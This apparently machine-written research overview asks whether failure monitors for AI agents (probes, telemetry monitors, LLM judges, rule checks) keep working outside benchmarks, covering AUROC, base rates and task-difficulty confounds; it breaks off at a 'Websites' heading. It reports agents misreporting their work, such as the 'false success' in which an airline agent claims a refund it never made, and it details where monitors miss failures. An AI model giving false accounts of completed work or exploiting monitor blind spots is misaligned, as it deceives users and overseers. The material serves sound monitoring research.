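# Do failure monitors validated on benchmarks keep working on deployed AI agents?

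## What is a failure monitor, and what would it mean for one to transfer?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in steps. It calls a tool, such as a booking system, a web browser or a code editor, reads the result, and chooses the next call. A run is one attempt at a task. A failure monitor is a separate system that scores how likely a run is to fail, either during the run or afterward, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The alarm may stop the run, send the agent back a few steps, or bring in a person.

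Researchers mostly build and test these monitors on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks that a program can grade. Many benchmarks consist of simulated shops, scripted tools and customers played by another language model. Once deployed, a monitor has to work on agents that use real tools, websites and codebases. A distribution shift is any difference between the data used to build and test a monitor and the data it receives in use. The domain gap is the shift between a test environment and a deployment, together with the resulting change in performance. The size of this gap determines whether a benchmark score helps predict the alarms an operator will get.

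Monitoring a run also differs from the older problem of judging how uncertain a model is about a single answer. Each action an agent takes affects what it observes next, so a monitor has to predict whether the whole sequence will fail (*Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals*, 2026).

### One run, four monitors

Suppose a passenger asks an airline's AI agent to cancel a booking and refund it. The agent looks up the reservation, reads the fare rules, and replies that it has refunded $686 to the passenger's card, but the database shows no refund. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) calls this a false success, meaning that the agent's closing message reports a completed action that the records contradict. Of 9,876 runs on tau2-bench, a simulated customer-service benchmark, 1,730 failed, and 616 of those failures were false successes.

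A probe is a small classifier that reads the internal activations of the model it monitors. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) took the hidden state (the list of numbers a model passes from layer to layer) at the last token of each action and fitted a logistic regression that turns it into a probability of eventual failure. On the airline run, such a probe would produce a score after the first lookup, well before the false reply. In their two test environments, a crafting game and a simulated shop, probes gave a useful signal from the first round, while a scorer that used only outward behaviour stayed close to chance until about the third or fourth. Probes require access to the model's internals, which an operator who rents a model over the internet rarely has.

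A telemetry monitor uses only what can be observed from outside the model: outputs, tool calls, errors and timing. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) describes one that learns only from healthy runs. It predicts each step from the previous ones and adds up the prediction errors, so a looping agent or a string of tool errors raises the total. It could miss the airline run, where every call succeeded, the timing was ordinary, and the only oddity was that the refund call never came. Dubey found that the monitor has similar trouble with runs that stop without finishing. A monitor that uses the wording of the agent's messages has more evidence in a case like the airline run. Advani trained simple classifiers on that wording. When the most suspicious 10% of runs were flagged, one classifier caught 72% of the false successes, though half its alarms were wrong.

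An LLM judge is a language model prompted to judge whether a run is failing or has failed. In the same test, the best judge caught 13%. The judges tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence that the work was complete, but a false success also ends with such a message.

What a judge catches depends heavily on what it is shown and what it is asked to check. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) simulated a refund desk with seven tools and inserted single faults into correct scripted runs, such as a refund issued without the eligibility check. A judge that received only the request and the final reply could not tell 200 of these faulty runs from their correct originals, because the replies were identical. The same model, shown every step and told to check each one, flagged all 200 and none of 100 clean runs. But when the fault was an invented promise added to the reply, it caught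 only 9 of 50. That result is worrying for the airline, because its agent's falsehood was also in the reply. Prompts also differ in which part of the run they cover. *Sentry* (2026) instructs the judge to ignore whether the run finally succeeds and decide only whether its latest stretch contains a failure.

The last kind of monitor, a deterministic check, is a fixed rule that verifies a fact about the run. For the airline, the rule could be that any refund the reply mentions must match a successful refund call, and it would fire at once. A check misses faults its author did not foresee. Mohammadi's eight rules caught every fault of four types but none of the other two types. Still, checks do well where they apply. Dubey compared checks that recomputed an agent's stated total from its tool results with a telemetry monitor on the same episodes. The checks caught 60% of failures with no false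 alarms in 63 healthy runs, while the telemetry monitor caught 54% with 11 false alarms. Dubey had written the checks after inspecting failures from that set, so the fairer figure comes from 120 later runs, where the unchanged checks caught 54% of failures, again with no false alarms.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A monitor's score ranks runs from least to most suspicious. The threshold is chosen separately and sets the score at which alarms begin. It determines the detection rate, which is the share of failing runs that trigger an alarm, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of healthy runs that do. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

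Ruan and colleagues show how much this choice matters. They used their scores to abort runs early and save computation. When they allowed the system to abort 10% of the runs that would have succeeded, their best setting cut the generated text by 60%. When they allowed only 5%, the reduction fell to 45%. They also point out that checking a run repeatedly creates more opportunities for error. Two checks that each stop 2% of the runs that would have succeeded will together stop 2% to 4% of them, depending on how many runs both checks would stop.

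AUROC measures only how the scores order the runs, without a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failing run scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. If two failing runs score 0.9 and 0.4 and two healthy runs score 0.6 and 0.2, the failing run scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average. Researchers usually compute AUROC over many tasks at once, though some also report a within-task AUROC, which compares only runs of the same task by the same agent.

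A common way to set the threshold is conformal calibration, which uses a quantile of the scores from a batch of calibration runs. This keeps the error rate below a chosen bound, provided new runs come from the same distribution. For example, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from successful runs, aiming for a false-alarm rate of at most 5%.

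The operator who receives the alarms cares most about precision, the share of alarms that are real failures. Precision depends on the base rate, the share of all runs that fail. With base rate b, detection rate t and false-alarm rate f,

precision = b·t / (b·t + (1 − b)·f).

Take a monitor that detects half of all failures and raises false alarms on 1% of healthy runs, and let it watch 10,000 runs.

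| Setting | Failing runs | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark, half the runs fail | 5,000 | 2,500 | 50 | 98% |
| Deployment, 1% of runs fail | 100 | 50 | 99 | 34% |
| Same deployment, false-alarm rate 17% | 100 | 50 | 1,683 | 3% |

Only the share of failing runs changes between the first two rows, yet two alarms in three are false in the second. In the last row, the false-alarm rate also rises to 17%, the rate of Dubey's telemetry monitor in the comparison above, and the operator gets about 34 false alarms for every real one. To get back to one false alarm per real one at a 1% base rate, this monitor would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.5%.

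A benchmark on which half the runs fail is realistic. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) lists failure rates between 52% and 83% for three large collections of agent runs. Mohammadi's test set was three-quarters faulty by design, and about 85% of the reply-only judge's alarms on it were correct. That share, the judge's precision, would fall to 9% in traffic with 5% faults. The step-checking judge's precision would stay at 100%, but that figure rests on only 100 clean runs without a false alarm. Such a sample is compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 3.6%, which would reduce precision to 55%.

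### What can transfer

A monitor's ranking of runs, its threshold, and the benefit of acting on its alarms can each transfer from benchmarks to deployed agents, and some can transfer when others don't.

Dubey tested the telemetry monitor on AFTraj-2K, a collection of runs from other people's agents. The monitor still ranked failing runs above healthy ones reasonably well, with an AUROC of 0.745. But at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it detected 4.8% of the failures, about the share that random alarms would detect at that rate. This was partly because 61% of the failures ended within three steps of going wrong, which gave the score little time to build up. An operator can often fix a misplaced threshold by recalibration, which means refitting the threshold or the monitor's baseline for healthy behaviour on runs from the new deployment. Moving the threshold will not help, however,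 if the monitor no longer ranks failing runs above healthy ones.

Even good ranking and a sensible threshold do not guarantee that the alarms are worth acting on. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a language-model critic that reached an AUROC of 0.94 on tasks it had never met. They then let its alarms interrupt agents in mid-run, either by undoing the last action or by adding a warning. One model's success rate dropped by 26 percentage points, while another's barely moved. Their explanation is a piece of bookkeeping. Interruptions rescue a share r of the runs that would have failed and ruin a share d of those that would have succeeded, so with failure rate b the net change in success is b·r − (1 − b)·d. That is positive only when

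b > d / (r + d).

In a pilot on ALFWorld, a simulated household where one agent failed about 89% of the time, r was about 12% and d about 56%. The break-even failure rate was therefore 82%, so interruption should have helped slightly. In the full test it added 2.8 points. At a failure rate of 1%, as in the table, r would have to be more than 99 times d. Few interventions that disturb any healthy runs could meet that requirement, so an intervention needs to disturb almost none of them. Dubey rolled back only runs that a deterministic check had flagged, broke no correct run, and raised task success from 52% to 73%. An alarm that merely queues a finished run for human review also avoids the problem, but it takes up the reviewer's time.

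### Three ways a deployment can differ

The inputs can change while the task stays the same. In *ReliabilityBench* (2026), which tests agents under production-like stress, rate-limit errors led agents to abandon tasks when a retry would have been enough, and changes in the format of a tool's data caused errors that carried into later calls. A monitor built only on runs where tools responded promptly and in one format may score such runs as abnormal whether or not they fail. That would change its false-alarm rate even if it still ranked failed runs above successful ones.

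The failure rate can change. The table shows a case where it changes but the detection and false-alarm rates don't, and precision falls sharply. A change in the failure rate also alters the benefit of acting, since b is on one side of the inequality above.

A signal can also change its meaning, which does the most damage because it affects how the monitor ranks runs. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite an analysis of 9,374 coding-agent runs by Mehtiyev and Assunção, who found that an agent's failed runs are longer than its successful ones, but that the relation often reverses when different agents are compared on the same task. A monitor that learned from one agent to treat long runs as failing could therefore rank another agent's runs backwards. Fixed rules can have the same problem. Mohammadi added a rule that required tool calls to follow the order of the scripted runs, and it caught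 all 50 faults of one type with no false alarms on the clean scripts. When a live model ran the refund desk, the rule flagged 27 of the 47 runs that the original checker had passed, mostly because the agent escalated a case more than once. Departures from the script, which had indicated faults on the benchmark, were often just the agent's habit in live use.

### Why robotics is the natural comparison

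Roboticists have dealt with a version of this problem for longer. Trials on physical machines are slow and can break things, so they often develop control policies and failure detectors in simulators before trying them on hardware. Agia defines a failure detector as a function that takes the history of states and actions so far and returns "ok" or "failure" at each step. Agia tests one on simulated tasks and on a real robot that pushes a chair. The same definition fits a text agent, with messages and tool results in place of camera images.

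The analogy is weaker when it comes to what a simulator gets wrong. A robot's simulator only approximates friction, contact and light. A text agent's test environment can run the real software, such as the same database or compiler, so there may be almost no gap in that respect. Users, live websites and failures are much harder to imitate. At Mohammadi's refund desk, the step-checking judge flagged 44 of 50 injected failures (ones the experimenter causes deliberately) in which the run stopped too early. A live model then handled 60 requests and produced 13 organic failures, meaning ones that arise unprompted. All 13 were also early stops, but the judge flagged only 6 in a later rerun. In the seven it missed, the agent had looked up the order, stopped, and written a reply that read like a resolution, a pattern the fault injector never generated. Thirteen cases from one model are few, but tests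 also missed failures in a production system. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) followed a personal-assistant agent system that ran behind 4,286 unit tests and 827 governance checks. Its silent failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days, and the longest-lived occurred between components, where no test ran.

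## What does a monitor's benchmark score measure?

A monitor can rank failing runs above healthy ones on a benchmark without detecting much about the runs themselves. Some benchmark tasks are harder than others, failing runs are often longer, and a single model usually plays all the customers. A monitor fitted to these patterns gets a good AUROC as long as they hold. Deployment involves different tasks and customers, and the monitor may have learned little that helps it detect failures there.

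### Recognising a hard task

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues illustrate the problem with two tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which coding agents repair real reported bugs. Both tasks come from Django, a web framework, and one agent attempted each task ten times. It solved the easy task nine times and the hard task once. A predictor that ignored the runs and scored every attempt by its task's failure rate would give 0.1 to each attempt at the easy task and 0.9 to each attempt at the hard one.

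Ten runs failed (one easy, nine hard) and ten succeeded (nine easy, one hard). The AUROC compares each failed run with each successful one, which makes 100 pairs, and counts a tie as half.

| Failing run | Healthy run | Pairs | Scores | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task | Easy task | 9 × 9 = 81 | 0.9 against 0.1, right order | 81 |
| Easy task | Hard task | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0.1 against 0.9, wrong order | 0 |
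| Easy task | Easy task | 1 × 9 = 9 | tie | 4.5 |
| Hard task | Hard task | 9 × 1 = 9 | tie | 4.5 |

The credit adds up to 90 out of 100, an AUROC of 0.90. The only pairs from the same task are the 18 ties, which earn 9 out of 18, so the within-task AUROC is 0.50, or chance. An operator with this predictor would know which task was more likely to fail, but not which of its ten attempts was going wrong.

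The AUROC over all pairs, called the pooled AUROC, is a weighted average:

pooled = w × within-task + (1 − w) × cross-task,

where w is the share of failing–healthy pairs in which both runs come from the same task. In the example w is 0.18 and the cross-task AUROC is 81/82, or 0.988, which again gives 0.90. Two tasks keep w fairly large. In a benchmark with hundreds of tasks, almost every pair joins runs of different tasks, and w all but disappears.

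Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, derives the same formula for the written reasoning of language models. Bulut also notes that w is zero if a benchmark contains only one attempt per problem, because there are no same-problem pairs. The pooled score, however high, could then come entirely from the difficulty of the problems.

### What remains when the task is held fixed

Separating the two parts requires repeated attempts, so Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues gathered public collections in which agents had tried the same tasks several times. The tasks are mostly coding tasks, except in LiveClawBench, which covers ten domains.

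| Collection | Runs | Tasks | Models acting as agent | Model–task combinations with both outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 80,036 | 3,591 | 3 Llama-3 models | 22.0% |
| SWE-rebench | 67,074 | 6,306 | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 27.6% |
| LiveClawBench | 6,834 | 134 | 17 models | 21.9% |
| Latent Programming Horizons | 5,000 | 500 | Laguna-XS.2 | 40.6% |
| Latent Programming Horizons | 5,000 | 500 | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 34.8% |

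A task that an agent always solves or always fails has no failing–healthy pairs, so it doesn't count toward the within-task score. This and the number of tasks keep w very small. No reported value exceeds 0.07%, so at least 99.93% of the comparisons behind a pooled AUROC are between different tasks or models. On the Laguna runs, if a monitor improved from chance to perfect ranking within tasks and its cross-task ranking stayed the same, its pooled AUROC would rise by about 0.0003.

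Two of the collections mix several models, so some cross-task pairs also compare a weak agent with a strong one. This mattered little on LiveClawBench, where the model's identity alone gave a pooled AUROC of 0.568. The task's difficulty tier and domain, which the benchmark's makers assigned, gave 0.826.

The researchers then compared two kinds of predictor. One was a difficulty oracle, which scores each run by how often the same model fails that task and never looks at the run. For the pooled figure they left the scored run out of its own average. The other was an ordinary monitor, trained on the opening turns of each run. It used features such as message lengths, error words, repetition and the variety of tools, and no task appeared in both its training and its test data. These are the results on the SWE-agent runs:

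| Predictor | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor after 2 turns | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| Monitor after 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| Monitor after 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| Monitor after 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| Difficulty oracle, no turns | 0.945 | 0.500 |

The oracle is by far the best failure monitor in the table by pooled score. The contrast between pooled and within-task scores was sharper on the SWE-rebench runs, where the trained monitor's pooled score was about 0.67 but its within-task score stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 from the second turn to the twentieth.

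A monitor with a different design and high published scores also did poorly after one turn, so these results may not be due simply to weak monitors. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) reports held-out AUROCs of up to 0.94 for a monitor that reduces each run to a sequence of action types, maps which actions tend to follow which, and predicts failure from the run's path through the map. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt this monitor and matched its published result on complete SWE-agent runs (0.806 against 0.799). After one turn, it scored 0.565 pooled and 0.507 within tasks.

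They also ran EarlyEval, a monitor released by Shi and colleagues, on the SWE-rebench data. Its pooled AUROC was as high as 0.72 before the agent had taken any steps, when the monitor had only the task to go on. Its within-task AUROC was exactly 0.500 at that point and between 0.45 and 0.52 over the first five steps. Dubey's telemetry monitor, which had ranked other people's runs reasonably well on AFTraj-2K, did poorly here even on pooled AUROC, scoring 0.44 to 0.55 through thirty steps. Probes on hidden states averaged about 0.51 within tasks.

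Bulut's experiment on reasoning gives independent support. Bulut rebuilt a published probe that predicts correctness from the first four tokens, using 128 mathematics problems with 256 attempts each. The probe scored 0.849 when all problems were pooled, but 0.496 on the 22 problems with enough failures and successes to compare. Bulut also scored 192,315 public answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 using only the success of other attempts at the same problem. This method reached 0.873, which is within the range of 0.79 to 0.95 that papers report for probes of a model's internals.

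Runs may still contain early signs of failure. The probe test on the Laguna runs had 142 usable tasks, enough to rule out a within-task AUROC of about 0.554 or more, but not one of 0.53. Bulut found that a probe trained to ignore differences between problems detected a weak signal, with an AUROC of 0.556 after 32 tokens, but much of it came from three problems where failures were rare.

The oracle uses a record of earlier attempts that an operator facing a new task would not have. Predictors restricted to the issue text and the repository's name reached pooled AUROCs of only 0.60 and 0.62 on unseen tasks. Better estimates of difficulty are possible, since Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite work by Ge and colleagues in which task features alone gave 0.841 on held-out SWE-bench Verified tasks. The pattern also appears outside code. On tau2-bench, scoring runs by the failure rate of the other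 attempts gave a median pooled AUROC of 0.855 across 18 combinations of domain and agent.

### How good the signal has to be, and when it arrives

An operator who wants to stop bad runs early needs the within-task signal. To find out how strong that signal must be, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded Laguna runs under a fixed budget of tokens (the units of text a model processes) and counted how many different tasks were solved. They added artificial monitors whose within-task AUROC after five turns they could set. Stopping runs began to increase the number of tasks solved at an AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens and about 0.93 with 5 million. The real early monitors scored 0.50 to 0.55.

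These thresholds apply only to one collection and one way of using the saved tokens. On SWE-rebench, even a perfect monitor brought no gain at budgets between 2 and 10 million tokens, and helped only at 25 million. The break-even point would be different in a deployment where each failing step does damage as well as using tokens.

Predicting difficulty is still useful because it helps an operator decide where to spend effort. In the same replays, a policy that chose tasks by their estimated chance of success per token, with initial estimates based on another model's record on them, solved 162 tasks with 2 million tokens. Taking the tasks in turn solved 53, and a policy with perfect knowledge of the success rates solved 173. Adding a real monitor to such a policy on the Laguna runs lowered the count by 0.6 to 4.2 tasks, a change too small to distinguish from zero. The policy relied on each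 task's average token use and another model's earlier attempts at the same tasks, which a new deployment would not have.

Difficulty can also help an operator decide which finished runs a person should check, but only if the monitor can recognise it in the new setting. A monitor that has learned which Django issues are hard may be unable to identify hard refund requests.

The other reply is that five turns is early. In a fixed set of SWE-agent runs, all at least ten turns long, within-task AUROC rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, built a coding monitor that takes advantage of this by raising no alarms in the first 20 steps. It is trained partly on pairs of successful and failed runs of the same task, compared at similar stages, and it also learns to estimate how many of the required tests the agent's code would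 pass so far.

With a false-alarm rate of about 5%, stopping the flagged runs saved 20.4% of all tokens, compared with 11.4% for a rule that used only the step count. With a false-alarm rate of 25%, the system restarted each flagged run and offered the new attempt the code edits from the old one. The share of solved tasks rose from 66.6% to 71.8%, but only to 66.8% when the system restarted runs without the edits.

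The monitor caught more failures than the step-count rule, so it used something besides the length of the run, but that could have been the difficulty of the task, because the monitor also receives the text of the issue. When Wang and colleagues tested the monitor without the recent steps, it caught 22.8% of failures at the 5% setting, compared with 30.5% for the full version and 19.8% for the step-count rule. What happened in the run therefore improved detection, but a good part of the total seems to have come from the task and the number of steps.

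Across the 17 models in the LiveClawBench data, within-task AUROC tended to be lower for more capable models, with a correlation of −0.66. It was 0.832 for the weakest model and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. The models differed in other ways too, so capability may not be the cause. Still, a monitor validated on weak agents, which supply plenty of failures to learn from, may perform worse on the stronger agent that a company deploys.

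### Length, position and silent failures

A simple rule can use run length to flag failures without a model. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, advise against monitoring coding agents by run length alone, because they found that its relationship with failure reversed between agents. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), who set out to measure how much a monitor adds to such simple rules in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found a similar instability in customer service.

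Naagarajan and Streif's benchmark, SILENT-Bench, builds on τ-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. An agent uses a fixed set of tools to serve an airline or shop customer played by another language model, and a program checks the final state of the database to decide whether the agent succeeded. Naagarajan and Streif recorded the agent's hidden state just before each action. They studied silent failures, in which the agent misses the goal without a crash. Most of those in the benchmark are omissions, where the agent stops, often handing the customer to a human, while it could still reach the goal. The main test set has 660 runs by Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and only 64 of them succeeded.

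The monitor needs no examples of failure. It takes the hidden states from successful runs and computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each of their d dimensions. For a new step with hidden state h_t, the score is

z_t = ‖(h_t − μ) / σ‖ / √d.

A step's score is the root mean square, over all dimensions, of its distance from the healthy mean in standard deviations. A step two standard deviations from the mean in every dimension scores 2. A run's score is that of its highest-scoring step, and the alarm threshold is a quantile of the scores of successful runs. When testing a successful run, the researchers leave it out of the reference.

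| Signal | AUROC on the 660 runs |
|---|---|
| Distance of activations from healthy runs | 0.787 |
| Step count | 0.716 |
| Transcript length | 0.640 |
| Distance of text from healthy runs | 0.551 |
| LLM judge | 0.433 |

The activation monitor's AUROC of 0.787 is 0.29 above chance but only 0.07 above that of a step counter. After the researchers removed the part of each score that transcript length could predict, the monitor's AUROC was 0.679. Length was also an unreliable predictor of failure. Its AUROC was 0.740 on airline tasks, where failing agents worked longer before giving up, and 0.456 on retail tasks, where failing runs were slightly shorter. A monitor that had learned from the airline runs to treat long conversations as a sign of failure would have done worse than chance on the retail tasks.

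The judge labelled 99% of the runs as failures, and the probabilities behind its verdicts did not separate failed runs from successful ones either. A successful run on τ-bench can end in the same polite hand-off as a run that omitted a required action, so the transcript does not always show whether the run failed. This result comes from one judge with one prompt, but Advani tried five judges with five prompting strategies on tau2-bench, and none exceeded an AUROC of 0.65. Advani's text classifiers did better, but their scores depended on how similar the training and test runs were. One had an AUROC of 0.94 when training and test runs shared tasks, 0.83 on unseen tasks, and 0.67 when it was moved between the airline and retail domains, because it had relied on vocabulary specific to each.

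Many SILENT-Bench failures are not entirely silent, because some tool call returned an error. Naagarajan and Streif repeated the test using only runs without such errors, 73 failures and 62 successes from two sets of runs. The activation monitor's AUROC fell to 0.624, with a 95% interval from 0.523 to 0.720. This figure is more relevant to failures that leave no outward sign, which are the ones an operator most needs a monitor to catch. It may still overstate how well the monitor detects failure, because these AUROCs pool runs from many tasks and the monitor could be partly recognizing hard tasks.

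The position of the decisive step, the one at which failure became unavoidable, can make a benchmark score even more misleading. Some monitors also have to name this step. A rule that always names the last step, without looking at the run, was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time on three parts of the benchmark, more often than any method the researchers tried there. The rule does well because of how omissions are labeled. An omission has no step that makes the goal unreachable, so by convention its label is the point where the agent gave up, which is nearly always at the end.

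The researchers replayed each failing run to check whether it had a decisive step, one after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right database. Only 66 of 596 failures had one. On a subset of 38 failures with such a step, the best rule based only on a step's position was right 44% of the time, about the same as random guessing (43%). On Who&When, a collection of failures in multi-agent systems, several published systems that read the run clearly beat positional rules.

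### Changing who plays the customer

The text monitor in the table scored much higher on an earlier set of 165 runs, in which GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, played the customer. Naagarajan and Streif then replaced GPT-4o with Qwen2.5-32B, an open model they could run themselves. The agent stayed the same and still generated its text deterministically.

| Model playing the customer | Runs (successful) | Text monitor | Activation monitor |
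|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 165 (21) | 0.805 | 0.781 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 150 (13) | 0.547 | 0.810 |

With GPT-4o as the customer, the two monitors performed equally well, and an operator might have picked the text monitor because it needs no access to the agent's internals. With Qwen as the customer, the text monitor was close to chance. It compares only the agent's own messages with those from healthy runs, so the new customer must have affected it through the agent's replies. The researchers refitted the healthy reference for each customer, so an outdated reference did not cause the drop, and an operator who recalibrated after such a change would have seen it too.

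The size of the drop is less certain than the table suggests, because with only 21 and 13 successful runs, a few conversations can change an AUROC substantially. On airline tasks alone, the text monitor's score barely changed, from about 0.77 with GPT-4o as the customer to 0.745 with Qwen. The drop therefore came either from the retail runs, which included only five successes with one customer and, by subtraction, four with the other, or from scoring the two domains together. The main set of 660 runs, also with Qwen as the customer, shows a similar pattern. The text monitor scored 0.694 on airline tasks and 0.612 on retail, but only 0.551 on both combined.

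Even with those doubts, the result matters a great deal for transfer. Changing the language model that simulates the customer, which researchers seldom vary, reversed which monitor looked better, even though the tools, rules and agent stayed the same. Switching to real customers would be a bigger change. The activation monitor's steady performance is encouraging, but the evidence for it comes from the same few successful runs and one small agent.

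Other researchers have found that simulated users affect agents' own scores. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that GPT-4o's results as the agent on τ-bench depended on which model played the user. *UserProxyBench* (2026) cites several studies with similar findings. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes a cleaner design, in which people replace the simulator while the agent and the success rule stay fixed. Evaluating a monitor on those conversations would test it under the change from simulated to real users that deployment brings.

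### What to report beside the score

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues recommend publishing the within-task AUROC and the weight w alongside the pooled figure. They also warn that researchers sometimes test monitors at a set fraction of a run's length, such as 25%, even though nobody knows the final length while the run is still going. A rebuilt version of Cho and colleagues' monitor scored 0.630 at the 25% mark and 0.566 after a fixed number of turns that covered about as much of the run. Final length alone scored 0.614, so much of the advantage at the 25% mark came from knowing how long the run would last.

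This and the comparisons above suggest a short list of baselines. The row on simulated users is an inference from the customer swap, not an established practice.

| Reported result | Baseline or check | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled AUROC | A predictor that uses only the task; within-task AUROC and w | Recognising hard tasks |
| Detection during a run | Step count and transcript length, fitted separately in each domain | Treating long runs as failures |
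| Early detection | Predictions after a fixed number of turns | Using the run's final length |
| Naming the decisive step | The best rule based on position alone | Exploiting how the labels were written |
| Any score from simulated conversations | The same test with a second model as the user | Dependence on one simulator |
| Tokens saved or tasks solved | Choosing tasks by difficulty under the same budget | Crediting the monitor for better allocation |

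Most of these take almost no extra work, since they reuse existing runs. The within-task score takes more because it needs both a success and a failure on the same task. If an agent solves a task with probability q, then r attempts produce at least one of each with probability 1 − qʳ − (1 − q)ʳ. Ten attempts produce both outcomes for about 65% of tasks at q = 0.9, but for fewer than 10% at q = 0.99, so a within-task test needs more repetitions when the agent is more reliable. Where an evaluator can run only one attempt per task, Bulut recommends testing whether the monitor improves on a predictor given only the question.

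## How do benchmark environments differ from real tools, websites and codebases?

The record a monitor checks depends on both the agent and its environment. If a real website responds differently from a simulated one, the agent takes different steps, and the monitor receives a different record even when the model and the request are the same.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, sort such differences with the Markov decision process, the standard description of step-by-step decisions in reinforcement learning. It covers the observations the agent receives, the actions it can take, the transitions by which the environment responds, and the reward that scores the outcome. For an agent with policy π, meaning its way of choosing actions, the gap is

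G(π) = ψ_s(π) − ψ_r(π),

where ψ_s measures performance in the simulated environment and ψ_r measures the same thing in the real one. The definition comes from reinforcement learning, where *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025) applies it to policies that learn in a simulator.

A monitor also has a gap between benchmark and deployment performance, measured by AUROC or detection rate rather than the agent's success rate. This gap can change independently of the agent's. An agent may fail more often in deployment, but in such obvious ways that a monitor does better there. Even if the agent copes well with new conditions, its runs may be unlike any in the monitor's training data, which could make the monitor less accurate. Nearly all published comparisons measure the agent's gap, so conclusions about monitors drawn from them are mostly inference.

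### Four places where a difference can enter

A monitor's inputs change when users write differently from the prompts in a benchmark. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-5's tool calls went wrong 13.5% of the time for English requests and 28.5% of the time for Chinese ones. For Qwen3-Next-80B, an open model, the rate rose from 5.5% to 46.5%. The models often interpreted the request correctly and chose the right tool, but filled in a value in Chinese where the tool expected English. A telemetry monitor would receive a normal-looking call, perhaps followed by an error. A monitor that compares a conversation's wording with that of successful English runs could score every Chinese conversation as unusual, even when the agent succeeds.

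Benchmarks tend to offer a short list of distinct tools, whereas a deployed agent may get tools from several suppliers with overlapping names and purposes. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) cites a bug report in which two tool servers registered the same tool name and OpenAI's agent software froze. A frozen run produces no further steps, so a monitor that scores steps would also need to track elapsed time to detect the freeze. Unfamiliar tools are also a problem for a monitor like Cho and colleagues', which depends on a map of known action types.

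An agent's actions have different results in deployment because real tools time out, limit requests and reject expired credentials. Zhou and colleagues found a report that the default setting in LangChain, a widely used agent framework, let an agent wait forever for a slow tool. On a benchmark with perfectly reliable tools, an error message usually means that the agent made a bad call, but in deployment the server may just have been busy. A monitor that counts errors may therefore raise more false alarms in deployment.

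A difference in reward changes the labels but not the monitor's inputs. Liu and colleagues point out that benchmarks usually score accuracy and ignore cost and delay. A run that reaches the right answer through an expensive tool is therefore healthy on the benchmark but may be a failure for the company paying for it. A monitor trained on the benchmark's labels would still rank that run as healthy.

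### Faulty messages, tools and connections

Zhou and colleagues measured how much each kind of difference harms the agent. They took 199 tasks from five tool-use benchmarks, each with a single request and a known correct tool call. They devised 22 types of fault, linked each to a bug report or a peer-reviewed study, and produced 3,522 faulty versions of the tasks. They tested 21 models, mostly open ones with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, plus OpenAI's o4-mini.

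| Part | Types of fault | Example | Typical fall in accuracy (points) | Fall for o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | 4 | Typing errors in the request | Under 5 | 4.9 |
| Action | 6 | A second tool with the same name and wrong parameters | 10 to 20 | 15.7 |
| Reward | 6 | A wrong tool with "Fast" or "Budget" in its name | About 40 | 32.6 |
| Transition | 6 | The first call returns a timeout | About 30 | 27.6 |

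The "reward" category fits these tests loosely, because cost and speed appear only as text in the tools' descriptions and could equally count as observations. The typical mistake was choosing a tool whose name suggested a saving even though its description listed a higher cost.

Larger models were not reliably more robust. Runtime errors lowered Qwen3's accuracy by 29.3 points at 8 billion parameters and by 37.7 points at 32 billion. All these models are well behind the frontier of late 2026, so the figures may overstate the problem for current agents. The harness also replaced the first tool response with an error in every transition test. If only 2% of runs hit such an error, a 30-point drop in accuracy on those runs would lower average accuracy by about 0.6 points. An operator would need to know how often each fault occurs to predict a deployment's failure rate from the table.

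Zhou and colleagues sorted 808 failures that one 3-billion-parameter model produced after runtime errors. In 53%, the model made another call with the wrong tool or arguments, typically retrying the same tool with a small change. In the other 47%, it stopped calling tools and wrote a message, often advising the user to try again later. A telemetry monitor should detect the repeated calls more easily than the early stops, though the study did not test monitors.

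Misleading tool descriptions did the most harm to the agents, and they may also leave the least evidence, because the agent calls the wrong tool but the tool works, so the timing and error log look normal. Typing errors hardly affect the agent but may shift the score of a monitor that uses text. An agent's loss of accuracy is therefore a poor guide to which faults will affect its monitor.

### Websites

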